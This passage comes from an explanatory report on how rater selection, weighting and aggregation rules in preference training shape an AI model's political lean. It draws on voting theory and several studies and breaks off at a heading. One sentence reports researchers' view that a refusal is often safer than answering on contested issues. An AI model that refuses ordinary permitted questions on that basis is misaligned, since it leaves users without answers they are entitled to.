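The choice of whose ratings to use matters only if groups prefer different answers. In a separate survey, Zhang, Milli and colleagues questioned nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of five countries. For a set of everyday requests, participants chose between answers that reflected different values, such as religious tradition or individual choice. Preferences varied widely within each country, but the overall pattern was similar in all five. The researchers suspect the countries were similar because the requests weren't political. For everyday requests, at least, including different kinds of people within a country may add more variety than including another country.

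Studies of offensive language have found more mixed results. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, had 262 Americans each rate 50 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. The sample came from a service that matches samples to the US population on sex, age and race. Black raters scored the same comments about 0.29 points higher than white raters did, and people aged 60 to 64 scored them about 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25. Men's and women's scores didn't clearly differ.

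Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed these ratings in *Who and What?* and found that no trait of the raters had a clear effect by itself. Unlike the original analysis, theirs allowed for some raters being stricter than others. Without that adjustment, one strict person's 50 ratings can look like 50 separate pieces of evidence about the effect of that person's age or race.

Traits did matter in combination. Hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters'. In another dataset, on hate speech, older raters tended to give lower ratings than younger ones if they were conservative and higher ratings if they were liberal. An analysis of age alone could miss this pattern because the two effects are opposite.

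Maurer and colleagues used a method designed to discard small and uncertain effects, so they may have missed some real differences. Still, their results are evidence against assuming that a rater's age, sex or race is a good guide to how that person will rate an answer.

### A study in the United States and Germany

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, measured differences between groups and then trained models on each group's ratings. Of the 1,095 people they recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, 563 lived in the United States, 525 lived in Germany, and seven didn't say where they lived. About 54% called themselves liberal or rather liberal, 27% centrist, and 19% conservative or rather conservative.

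All the prompts concerned gender, and some were hostile, such as a question about why Australian women are aggressive and stupid. The answers came from a small model without safety filters. To vary the answers, the researchers sometimes told the model to reply as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, or to focus on equality.

Each participant read five prompts with one answer to each. They rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the answer was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive and open, helpful, or stereotyped. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, with about three raters per answer. Raters gave different scores in 85% of cases, but this includes differences as small as "agree" against "strongly agree".

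Ali and colleagues estimated the effect of each trait while holding the others constant, and they report the effects as odds ratios. If half of one group agrees with a statement, its odds of agreeing are 1 to 1. An odds ratio of 1.27 gives a second group odds of 1.27 to 1, so about 56% of it agrees. The last column below shows this conversion for each clear difference.

| Groups compared | Statement | Odds ratio | Agreement in the first group if the second is at 50% |
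|---|---|---|---|
| Men with women | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men with women | Stereotyped | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives with liberals | Sensitive and open | 1.28 | 56% |
| Conservatives with liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black with white raters | Sensitive and open | 1.58 | 61% |
| Black with white raters | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
| Aged 51–60 with 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

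Ali and colleagues found that men rated answers as less toxic. Their figure of "18% less toxic" is a reduction in odds, and the difference in agreement is smaller. Raters' politics had no clear effect on ratings of toxicity, helpfulness or stereotyping, and living in Germany rather than the United States had no clear effect on any scale.

The researchers tested 70 differences, and seven passed the usual 5% threshold, when three or four would be expected to pass by luck. The two political differences had p-values of 0.006 and 0.01, so they are probably real but need replication. Both are averages over all the answers, so they don't show whether conservatives reacted differently to answers written in the voice of a Republican, which would be closer to a test of political preference.

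### Training on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train seven open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They trained one version on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness and another on the same number of conservatives' ratings. They did the same for white and Black raters, and for women's and men's ratings of toxicity. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored what the trained models wrote.

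Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware answers 4.9 percentage points more often than models trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on white and Black raters' ratings was 4.6 points. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's. In each comparison, the choice of raters affected the quality they had rated (emotional awareness or toxicity) but had no clear effect on the other.

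Liberals had been harder to please than conservatives, so the model may have learned a stricter standard from their ratings. Or GPT-4o-mini's scores may reflect a standard of emotional awareness closer to the liberals'. Two human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time, but they checked only 50 responses. Either way, the experiment shows that raters' politics can affect a model's manner. It didn't measure political positions, so it doesn't show that liberal raters produce a liberal assistant.

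Ali and colleagues also varied how they handled disagreement among raters about toxicity. All the methods made the models less toxic than before training.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | −0.229 |
| Keep the most common rating | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

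Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Part of the advantage may come from having more data, since requiring unanimity throws out about 85% of the answers. But averaging leaves one rating per answer, just as majority voting does, and it worked nearly as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting probably did worse because three people using a five-point scale often choose three different points. The researchers broke such ties at random, so the majority vote was often just one rater's choice.

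Moving from a yes-or-no scale to a five-point scale increased the reduction in toxicity by 0.044. Replacing majority voting with the full set of ratings increased it by 0.084. Both changes are larger than the 0.035 gap between training on women's and men's ratings. In this study, how ratings were collected and combined affected toxicity more than whose ratings were used.

That result may not carry over to politics. Nearly everyone wants an assistant to be less toxic, so a method that reduces toxicity more is better. But people disagree about the minimum wage, so a method that shifts the assistant's answers further toward one side helps only that side.

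### The same preferences in three populations

A developer can correct for the political mix of its raters by giving some ratings more weight than others. Each rating's weight is the rater's group's share of the reference population divided by that group's share of the raters. If conservatives are 35% of the population but 19% of the raters, each conservative's rating gets a weight of 35/19, or about 1.84.

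Suppose that 90% of liberals, 50% of the centre and 10% of conservatives prefer answer A, which argues for a minimum wage rise, to answer B, which argues against it. These rates are invented, but the first mix of raters below is the one from the US and German study. With that mix, A's share is

0.54 × 90% + 0.27 × 50% + 0.19 × 10% = 64%.

| Liberal, centre and conservative shares | Raters who prefer A | Score of A minus score of B | How often the assistant gives A |
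|---|---|---|---|
| 54%, 27%, 19% | 64% | 0.58 | 95% |
| 35%, 30%, 35% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 25%, 35%, 40% | 44% | −0.24 | 23% |

The last column assumes that the starting model gives both answers equally often and that the drift penalty has weight β = 0.2. No rater changes their mind between rows, so the choice of population alone turns an assistant that nearly always argues for the rise into one that usually argues against it.

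The effect is large because the invented groups are far apart. Ali and colleagues measured much smaller political differences. If half of liberals agreed that an answer was emotionally aware, their odds ratios imply that about 52% of centrists and 56% of conservatives would agree. Switching from the table's first population to its last would then raise overall agreement from 51.6% to 53.0%. Reweighting therefore matters most for answers that openly take a political side, and very little for qualities that both sides judge alike.

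Reweighting doesn't make Borda scores less sensitive to the mix of drafts in the pool. It also reduces precision, because the result depends more on fewer people. By a standard formula from survey research, the 1,095 raters provide about as much information as 910 equally weighted raters when adjusted to the second population, and about as much as 780 when adjusted to the third. This loss is tolerable, but it grows as the developer adjusts for more traits. The study had 46 raters over 60. If age and politics were unrelated, only about nine of them would be conservative, and their opinions would have to represent those of millions of people.

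### What new weights can't repair

Weighting relies on the conservatives in the sample resembling conservatives in general. People who rate AI answers on Prolific may be younger, better educated and more comfortable with technology than others who share their politics. Suppose 30% of the conservative raters prefer answer A, but only 10% of all conservatives do. Weighting to the 35/30/35 population then gives A 57% instead of 50%, which is still much closer than the unweighted 68%. However, weighting raises the error from unrepresentative conservatives from 3.8 points to 7, because their ratings count for more.

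Some evidence suggests that members of the same group rate differently from one another. In the US and German study, agreement on toxicity was only 0.33 among conservatives and 0.39 among liberals, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Maurer and colleagues split the raters in a large international dataset into two halves with similar demographic profiles, then looked for traits and text features that affected ratings of the same comments. Only about half of the effects appeared in both halves. A developer could recruit raters who match its reference population on every recorded trait and still get somewhat different results from a second sample matched the same way.

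Weighting can't make up for a group that has no raters. Agarwal and colleagues wanted people in five countries to judge the models they had trained on PLURAL, but Prolific had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Community Alignment required raters to know basic English, which excluded all Brazilians and Indians who speak none. Those people may differ from their English-speaking compatriots in education and politics, and the data can't show by how much.

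A developer that weights ratings by politics must also decide how to handle raters who don't place themselves on a left-right scale. In Community Alignment's balanced subsets, between 28% and 52% of raters either declined to state their politics or said they didn't think of themselves in those terms. The developer has to drop these raters, treat them as centrists or guess their politics. Treating them as centrists would make the Italian centrist group almost five times as large.

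Raters also can't choose an answer they aren't shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked models for four separate answers to each everyday prompt. On average, only 15% of these sets contained an answer that reflected traditional values. When they asked a model to write four answers together that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

They then tested whether the difference affected training, using a model rater that always preferred the more traditional answer. A small Llama model trained on separate answers from a single model gave the more traditional answer in 49% of comparisons with its original version, where 50% means no change. The figure was 56% with PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, and 81% with deliberately varied answers. Recruiting more raters with traditional values would have achieved little without changing the answers they saw.

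The size of the gap between people and models is less certain. In English, the models' usual answers matched the value preferences of only 41% of participants in the American survey. But that calculation leaves out every case in which a participant chose Llama's default answer, which Americans did 61% of the time. Many people may be fairly content with the usual answers even if they would choose something else from a more varied set.

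Political labels mean different things in different countries. Ali and colleagues placed Americans and Germans on one scale from liberal to conservative, while acknowledging that the two countries differ. Germany's main conservative party supports compulsory health insurance for everyone, which the left demands in the United States. Giving more weight to German centrists' ratings and less to American centrists' could therefore shift an assistant's answers on health care, even if the total share of centrists stayed the same.

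Party support is a more concrete measure, but it varies over time. Among the study's raters, 135 named the Greens as their party and 28 named the far-right AfD. In the German election of February 2025, a month after the ratings ended, the AfD won about 21% of the vote and the Greens about 12%. A developer could weight the ratings to match that result, but the match would last only until opinion changed. If the developer updated the weights after every election, the assistant's answers would follow the winners, and if it didn't, they would keep reflecting the electorate of 2025.

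## Can any rule for combining ratings be neutral?

Even a developer with a perfectly weighted sample of raters needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns their preferences into a ranking or choice of answers. Voting theorists have worked out which fair-sounding conditions such a rule can meet at the same time. Their results apply to any vote, including one in which raters choose between two paragraphs about the minimum wage.

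### Two answers

Suppose raters choose between two answers, L, which argues for raising the minimum wage, and R, which argues against it. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May studied rules that return a winner or a tie for every possible vote between two options. He proved that only simple majority rule treats all raters equally, treats both answers equally and responds to changes of mind. The last condition means that if L is tied or ahead and one rater switches from R to L, L must win.

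Suppose 100 raters choose between answers L and R. If a rule treats the raters equally, only the totals can matter. At 50 to 50, swapping the labels L and R leaves the totals unchanged, so a rule that also treats the answers equally must return a tie. If one rater then switches to L, responsiveness makes L the winner, and L stays the winner at 52, 53 and so on. The same holds for R.

None of these conditions concerns what the answers say, so at 60 to 40 the assistant argues for the rise with everyone.

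A developer can avoid this by giving up responsiveness. The assistant could argue for a side only if at least two thirds of raters preferred that side's answer, and otherwise present both cases. This rule still treats all raters alike and both answers alike, and at 60 to 40 it gives a two-sided answer. But six more raters could switch to L without changing the result, and at 70 to 30 the assistant would still take the majority's side.

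A rule that treats raters equally and answers equally must also allow ties. If it named L the winner at 50 to 50, it would have to name R once the labels were swapped, even though the totals would be the same. A casting vote for one rater would break the tie but treat raters unequally, and a default answer would treat answers unequally. A coin toss favours neither side in advance, but if the developer tosses once and trains on the result, every user gets the answer that won the toss.

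Standard training can unintentionally amount to such a toss. Suppose the population divides evenly but a sample of 100 raters splits 55 to 45 in favor of L, which is an ordinary sampling error. L's fitted score is then 0.2 above R's. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and the drift penalty has a weight β of 0.2, the trained assistant argues for the rise 73% of the time.

### Three or more answers

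In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about rules that turn several people's rankings into one collective ranking. With three or more options and at least two raters, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- Every case: the rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- Consistency: if the collective ranking puts one answer above another, and that answer above a third, it also puts the first above the third. Ties must be consistent in the same way.
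- Unanimity: if every rater prefers one answer to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two answers depends only on how raters order those two.
- No dictator: there is no rater whose preferences always become the collective ones, whatever everyone else thinks.

To see where the conflict comes from, suppose we add a balanced answer, B, which sets out both cases, and the raters form three equal groups.

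| Share of raters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | L | B | R |
| One third | B | R | L |
| One third | R | L | B |

The raters who rank B last may dislike hedging so much that they would rather read the other side's case. Two thirds of all raters prefer L to B, two thirds prefer B to R, and two thirds prefer R to L. These majorities form a Condorcet cycle, so there is no majority winner, even though each rater is consistent. Following the majority on every pair meets all of Arrow's conditions except consistency.

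The answers are also in symmetrical positions. Relabeling L as B, B as R and R as L gives the same three rankings, each held by a different third of the raters. A rule that treats all raters equally and all answers equally must therefore leave the three answers tied.

A developer who breaks the tie by dropping an answer decides the result. L beats B if R is dropped, B beats R if L is dropped, and R beats L if B is dropped.

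The mix of drafts can also break the tie, because standard training follows Borda scores, which depend on that mix. If half the drafts are balanced and a quarter argue for each side, the Borda scores are 0.54 for L, 0.50 for B and 0.46 for R. L scores highest because it beats the balanced drafts, which are the most common. With β at 0.2, answers that argue for the rise go from 25% to 49% of the total after training, and answers that argue against it fall from 25% to 9%. The trained assistant therefore leans left, even though the model started out even-handed and the raters as a whole favoured no answer.

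An and Du describe the best-known voting rules as different compromises between incompatible ideals. Borda's rule violates independence, which is why the drafts matter so much, but it has no built-in preference for left or right. Arrow's theorem shows that a developer must give up at least one attractive condition, but not that every rule favours a political side.

### From elections to reward models

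Researchers differ on how directly these results apply to preference training. According to Dai and Fleisig, a 2023 paper by Abhilash Mishra applies the conditions of voting theory to RLHF unchanged. In 2024, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues also recommended voting theory as a guide to handling disagreement, emphasising conditions about voters' behaviour. Dai and Fleisig think the conditions need translating first, because a reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen.

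Their version of unanimity covers the whole population, including people who never rated anything. If everyone prefers one answer to another by more than some margin, the preferred answer's score must be higher by more than that margin, even if both answers are new. This is harder to satisfy than the original condition. Other conditions have no clear counterpart. A rule against ties, for example, matters less when the goal is to score answers rather than elect one.

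Translating a condition can also change what it protects. Dai and Fleisig restate the condition that a majority winner must come first, using the average strength of preference instead of a head count. Suppose 60% of people prefer L by 1 point and 40% prefer R by 3 points. The average preference is 0.6 points in favour of R, so the restated condition requires R to score higher, even though most people prefer L.

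Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, notes that Arrow's theorem concerns rankings of separate options, whereas RLHF fits continuous scores to probabilistic choices. The theorem's formal conditions therefore don't apply directly to RLHF. Gârbacea still draws the theorem's central lesson that no way of combining conflicting preferences is value-neutral.

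Moving from rankings to scores does less to avoid Arrow's theorem than it seems to. Scores still put answers in an order, and raters' picks don't record how strongly they prefer one answer to another, which is information that could get around the theorem. If a developer had complete data on a fixed list of answers, Arrow's theorem would apply to the order the reward model produced. The cycle is a problem even without the theorem, since no set of scores can put L above B, B above R and R above L.

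Dai and Fleisig warn against concluding from Arrow's theorem that decisions based on direct public input are untenable. They argue that which of the theorem's conditions are worth keeping depends on the decision. For an assistant, consistency may be the easiest to give up, because an assistant can give different answers in different conversations, while a country can have only one minimum wage at a time.

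### When opinions lie on one line

Cycles disappear if the options can be put in an order where each rater likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Suppose five raters with preferences like this want minimum wages of $10, $12, $15, $18 and $20 an hour. The median rater wants $15. That amount beats any higher one with the votes of the raters who want $10, $12 and $15, and any lower one with the votes of those who want $15, $18 and $20.

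The economist Duncan Black described this result in 1948. With an odd number of such raters, majority votes always produce a consistent ranking, and the median rater's favourite comes first. Majority rule then meets all of Arrow's conditions except the requirement to work for every combination of rankings. The cycle of L, B and R doesn't fit on any line, because whichever answer goes in the middle, a third of the raters rank it last.

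The median also stays at $15 if the rater who wants $20 demands $100 instead, so that rater gains nothing by exaggerating.

The median depends on who the raters are. If two more people who want $20 join the five, the median rises to $18. Most of the American and German raters in the study by Ali and colleagues leaned liberal, so their median rater was a liberal. In a population with some centrists and as many conservatives as liberals, the median rater would be a centrist.

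Recommending the median amount would still mean taking a position, and a balanced answer that recommends no amount can't be placed on the line. Many questions also don't fit on one line. If raters disagree about both the level of the minimum wage and which workers it should cover, usually no proposal beats all the others.

### What the ratings leave out

May and Arrow assumed that the rule receives accurate preferences and can return any result. Preference training falls short on both counts.

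Some developers may want a rule that favours broad approval over answers that delight half the raters and annoy the rest. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. Both answers have an average value of 2. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's values together, ranks the first answer higher. With two raters, the first scores 2 × 2 = 4 and the second scores 3 × 1 = 3.

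If each rater makes only one comparison, the data can't support a rule that must distinguish indifference from division. A population that is indifferent between two answers produces the same 50 to 50 split as one that is bitterly divided.

Recording which choices came from the same rater can distinguish a bitterly divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose each rater compares two pairs of answers, each with one answer arguing for the rise and one arguing against it. In the divided population, half the raters choose the answer for the rise both times and half choose the answer against it both times. If everyone is indifferent and picks at random, about half the raters will choose one of each.

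A reward model may also be unable to express a preference that all raters share. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with three answers whose only measured feature has the values 0, 1 and 2. If that feature is length, the answers are short, medium and long. Suppose every rater prefers medium, then long, then short. A linear reward adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each unit of length, so it must rank either the longest or the shortest answer first, even though every rater prefers the medium one.

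More features would solve that problem, but Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that fitting a linear reward can still reverse a unanimous preference, even when another linear reward would respect every unanimous preference. According to Nasipuri and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) found that fitting won't reverse unanimous preferences if the comparisons are spread evenly over all directions in the space of features, but it can still reverse majority preferences.

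Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often a reward model reverses preferences that a group shares, using data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. Groups of five people had each ranked four statements written by a language model. The researchers sampled 500 questions at a time, represented each statement as 768 numbers and fitted a linear Bradley-Terry reward model. It reversed 2.24% of the preferences that all five people shared and 22.71% of those that only a majority shared. Their method, which penalises such reversals directly, cut the figures to 0.44% and 1.72%.

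Both methods were scored on the rankings used to fit them, so the gap may be smaller for new statements. Large reward models are also more flexible than a linear formula applied to fixed features. Still, the experiment shows that the rule a trained model applies can differ from the intended aggregation rule on a fifth of majority preferences. We can't tell from the counts whether the errors help one political side.

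Picks also hide how much each answer is worth to people. Gölz and colleagues, whose results Halpern and colleagues summarise, calculated how costly this can be. They assume that each person values every answer at between 0 and 1, and that an answer worth d more to a rater than its rival wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−ηd)),

where η measures how sensitive picks are to differences in value. They then compare the highest average value that any policy could achieve with the average value the rule delivers. The worst ratio consistent with the picks is the rule's distortion.

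For example, suppose η is 10, 55% of people value L at 0.3 and R at 0, and 45% value R at 1 and L at 0. People pick L 52% of the time, because the first group picks it 95% of the time even though it gains little from it. L's average value is 0.165 and R's is 0.45, so choosing R would deliver about 2.7 times as much value.

When η is large, the worst-case distortion of standard training without a drift penalty is at least about η and grows no faster than η². If each rater supplies one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. If these approximations hold at η = 10, the worst-case distortion would be at least 10 for standard training and at least 5 for the best possible rule. Typical distortion may be much smaller.

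A rule with low distortion isn't necessarily politically neutral. In the example, a developer who knew everyone's values and maximised their average would have the assistant argue against the rise to every user, because the people who opposed it cared more.

### Alternatives on two test cases

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to giving each answer a single score for everybody. The cycle is one test of these proposals. A second is a lopsided split, in which 80% of raters rank L, B, R and 20% rank R, B, L. Some rules need values as well as rankings, so suppose that in both tests each rater values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.7 and their last at 0.

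| Method | Cycle of equal thirds | 80 to 20 split |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, equal mix of drafts, β = 0.2 | Chance differences in the data favour one answer | L more than 99% of the time |
| Maximal lottery | Each answer a third of the time | L every time |
| Calibrated set of reward models, sampled at random | Each answer a third of the time | L 80% of the time, R 20% |
| Personalised models | Each user's favourite | L for 80% of users, R for 20% |
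| Serving the worst-off group | Each answer a third of the time | B every time |

If the users resemble the raters, all four alternatives produce the same overall mix on the cycle, but they differ on the lopsided split.

### Maximal lotteries

The margin of one answer over another is the share of raters who prefer it minus the share who prefer the other. A maximal lottery picks an answer at random, with probabilities set so that its expected margin against any other lottery is never negative. In the cycle, each answer has a margin of one third over one rival and minus one third against the other, as in rock-paper-scissors. Picking each answer with probability one third therefore gives an expected margin of zero against any other lottery.

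Nash learning from human feedback trains an assistant towards this result. It trains the assistant to produce answers that raters would prefer to an opponent's, rather than to raise a fixed score. The opponent is usually a version of the same assistant. Training aims for an equilibrium in which no opponent could win more than half of these comparisons.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested a method of this kind on a small Gemma model, using 2,048 synthetic comparisons of red, green and blue that formed a cycle. The model learned to name each colour about a third of the time, while a model given standard training named green every time. The preferences were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often real raters' political preferences form cycles.

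Maximal lotteries treat all raters equally and all answers equally. Adding an exact copy of an answer does not affect the result, though Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies still can. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only rule to satisfy a version of Arrow's conditions adapted to probabilities.

The drawback of a maximal lottery is that the assistant's answer varies when majority preferences form a cycle, and how often it gives each answer needn't match public support. Suppose the three groups in the cycle make up 45%, 35% and 20% of raters instead of equal thirds, and their favourites are L, B and R respectively. The maximal lottery gives L 60% of the time, B 10% and R 30%. B, the balanced answer, is the favourite of more raters than R but appears a third as often, because it loses heavily to L, the most common answer.

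When there is a majority winner, the assistant gives that answer every time instead of choosing by lottery, even if the majority is 51 to 49. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this as a merit because they want assistants to respect the majority. For political neutrality, however, it brings back the problem from the two-answer case.

### Calibrated sets of reward models

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training several reward models and giving each a weight. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that prefer one answer equals the share of raters who prefer it.

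Reproducing every two-thirds majority in the cycle exactly takes three models, one for each ranking in the table of raters, each with a weight of one third. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the majorities, and its average squared error is then 0.22 if each of its preferences counts as a prediction of 100%.

Halpern and colleagues proved that a small set of models can come close to calibration, although finding a perfectly calibrated one is computationally hard. They trained sets of up to eight models on four datasets, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single ranking on new requests. That baseline is fairly easy to beat, because a single Bradley-Terry model also predicts how divided raters are, and the comparison ignores those predictions.

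A calibrated set of reward models doesn't necessarily recover the raters' real views. Suppose half of raters rank three answers L, B, R and half rank them R, B, L. Every pair splits 50 to 50, as it would if half ranked them L, R, B and half B, R, L. The balanced answer, B, is everyone's second choice in the first population, but in the second it is the favourite of half and the last choice of the rest. The same set would be calibrated to both populations.

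What users see depends on how the developer uses the set of models. If the developer draws one model at random for each conversation, the answers are proportional overall, with L used in 80% of conversations and R in 20% in the lopsided split, but each user still gets one side's case. Showing answers from every model comes closer to Overton pluralism, and both sides appear whatever their weights. A developer could also let users choose a model that suits them.

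Halpern and colleagues also describe how to remove outlier reward models, which disagree with the population far more often than the best single model does. This could exclude extreme views, but it can also exclude ordinary minority views. If 10% of raters disagree with the other 90% on every pair, a model of the minority disagrees with a random rater 90% of the time, compared with 10% for a model of the majority. Whether the minority model counts as an outlier depends on a threshold the developer sets, much like the threshold for the Overton window.

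The researchers don't recommend their method for everything. On highly contested issues, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than having the assistant mirror the population's views. They add that an answer that seems neutral can contain hidden framing.

### Personalised models

Personalisation goes further by learning what each user prefers. In the cycle example, each user gets their favourite answer. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply here because the developer no longer needs to combine users' preferences about L, B and R.

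Gârbacea argues that standard training serves an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of raters want direct answers and 40% want caveats, a model trained on the combined ratings will be direct with everyone. Personalisation would help the 40% without making the assistant worse for the rest. This is a strong argument about tone and length, because giving one user a short answer doesn't harm anyone else.

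Political answers can affect other people through votes and public debate. In the lopsided split, a personalised assistant would argue for the rise with the 80% of users who support it and against it with the 20% who oppose it. This is reflective neutrality, but each user hears only one side. The assistant must also collect or infer users' political views, which creates a privacy risk.

Gârbacea's framework limits personalisation. It allows personalisation of style, requires safeguards for value-laden topics and keeps factual accuracy the same for everyone. The paper also recommends exposing users to diverse views. The developer then has to decide which views every user should see, which is again a collective choice.

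People also disagree about whether neutrality is desirable. Gârbacea cites research in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions, and takes this as a sign that standard training suppresses diversity of opinion. Someone worried about polarisation might welcome the same change. The figure alone doesn't show that combining raters' preferences caused the increase, since models can also learn to hedge from their instructions or training text.

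### Serving the worst-off group

Egalitarian rules choose the policy under which the worst-served group does best. MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies this idea by fitting separate reward models to groups of raters.

In the cycle, always giving the same answer leaves one group with a value of 0. Giving each answer a third of the time yields an average of about 0.57 for every group, and any other mix leaves the worst-off group with less.

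In the lopsided split, the rule chooses the balanced answer every time, which gives both sides 0.7. Arguing for the rise would give 1 to the 80% and 0 to the 20%. The result would be the same at 95 to 5, because the size of each group doesn't matter. If both sides valued the balanced answer at only 0.3, though, the rule would alternate between L and R, which gives each side an average of 0.5. The rule favours balance only when both sides value a fair summary more than an even chance of hearing their own case.

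Of the alternatives here, this one comes closest to equal approval, the standard of political neutrality that Stray and colleagues proposed. It treats groups equally, but not individual raters. In the lopsided split, 20% of raters have as much influence on the result as the other 80%. May's theorem shows that some such departure from treating raters equally is necessary unless the assistant simply follows the majority.

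The rule also needs information that ordinary ratings don't provide. It compares how much different groups value an answer, but a group's fitted scores mostly reflect how consistently its members pick one answer over another. Conservatives who agree with one another could get larger score differences than liberals who care just as much but disagree more. A developer could ask raters how satisfied they are with each answer, but would have to assume that both sides use the scale the same way. And because only the lowest value counts, a small group that dislikes every answer can determine the choice for everyone.

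Above all, someone has to list the groups. Suppose supporters and opponents of the rise both value the balanced answer at 0.7 and a longer answer that also covers wage subsidies at 0.6, so the rule chooses the balanced answer. The developer then adds a group of people who favour subsidies, and they value the balanced answer at 0.1 and the longer one at 0.6. The rule switches to the longer answer, although nobody has changed their mind.

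## How much of an assistant's political lean comes from the ratings?

Training combines the ratings into scores and uses them to adjust a model that already writes some answers more often than others. A developer could recruit equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning raters, count them equally, and still end up with a left-leaning assistant if the model leaned left before anyone rated it.

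### Balanced ratings on a lopsided model

Suppose that before preference training, a model answers the minimum wage question with a left-leaning argument 70% of the time, a balanced answer 20% of the time and a right-leaning argument 10% of the time. In the ideal solution, training multiplies each share by e^(score/β), where β is the weight of the drift penalty, and then rescales the shares to total 100%. If all three kinds of answer have the same score, the shares stay at 70%, 20% and 10%.

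If raters on both sides like the balanced answer, so that it scores one point more than the other two, then with β at 1 its weight rises from 20 to 20 × 2.718, or about 54. The others keep their weights of 70 and 10, so the new total is 134, and about 52% of answers argue left, 40% are balanced and 7% argue right. The assistant is more balanced, but it still argues for the rise seven times as often as against it. With β at 0.2, balanced answers make up 97% of the total, and the seven-to-one ratio persists in the other 3%.

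That ratio changes only if left-arguing and right-arguing answers get different scores. Let L and R be their shares of the assistant's answers. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

ln(L/R after training) = ln(L/R before training) + (score of L − score of R)/β.

The first term on the right is the starting model's contribution to the lean, and the second is the ratings' contribution. In the example, the starting model contributes ln 7, or about 1.95. If raters prefer left-arguing to right-arguing answers by 60 to 40, the score difference is about 0.41. The ratings then account for 17% of the final lean with β at 1 and 51% with β at 0.2. So the ratings' share depends on β, even for one model and one group of raters.

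To cancel the starting lean, the ratings have to favor the other side. With β at 1, the right-arguing answer would have to score 1.95 points more than the left-arguing one, which under the Bradley-Terry model means raters would prefer it in seven out of eight direct comparisons. With β at 0.2, they would have to prefer it in only about 60%.

The starting model in this formula has usually had supervised fine-tuning on example answers, so a political lean that remains after training on balanced ratings could come from those answers or from the base model's training text.

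### A test with Democratic and Republican answers

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues took 200 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. On each question, the most common answers among Democrats and Republicans fell on opposite sides of the scale. The researchers fine-tuned 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on reworded versions of half the questions, with mixes of answers ranging from all Republican to all Democratic. Among answers that matched either party, the share that matched the Democrats ranged from 0% to 99% across the copies. The researchers then trained each copy again on a second mix.

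A roughly even mix removed the lean from all 11 copies when the second stage was more supervised fine-tuning. With direct preference optimisation, an even mix left the copies close to where they had started, and the researchers needed comparisons that clearly favoured the other party to make a strongly partisan copy even-handed.

The difference arises because supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to match how often each answer appears in its training data, so a model that sees each of two answers half the time learns to give each half the time. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the starting model's relative probabilities based on which answers are preferred. If the comparisons on a question are evenly split, the best fit leaves those probabilities unchanged, so training does not correct a copy that gives the Democratic answer 95% of the time.

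Small training steps are unlikely to be the main reason the copies hardly moved. The researchers used a learning rate (the size of each training step) 40 times smaller for preference optimisation than for fine-tuning, but the same settings shifted neutral copies a long way when the comparisons were uneven.

The third method was a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from the differences in their rewards. For some partisan copies, no mix of rewards restored an even balance. Liu and colleagues point out that this method gets a weaker signal when most of the sampled answers are the same. They sampled eight answers per question. If a model argues against the minimum wage rise 1% of the time, 92% of batches contain no argument against it to reward.

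When Llama copies that started close to neutral were trained on uneven data, their agreement with the better-represented party exceeded that party's share of the data by an average of 12 percentage points across all the training methods. On the 100 questions that training hadn't covered, the copies still moved towards that party, but their agreement fell 5 points short of its share. Having the models write out their reasoning before choosing an answer removed most of the exaggeration.

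This is causal evidence, because the researchers controlled the mix and changed little else. It supports the formula's prediction that balanced comparisons preserve a starting lean. However, they had created that lean through brief fine-tuning, and a lean learned from a huge body of text might respond differently. Their models also only picked numbered options, which is very different from writing about the minimum wage.

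### When every comparison favours one side

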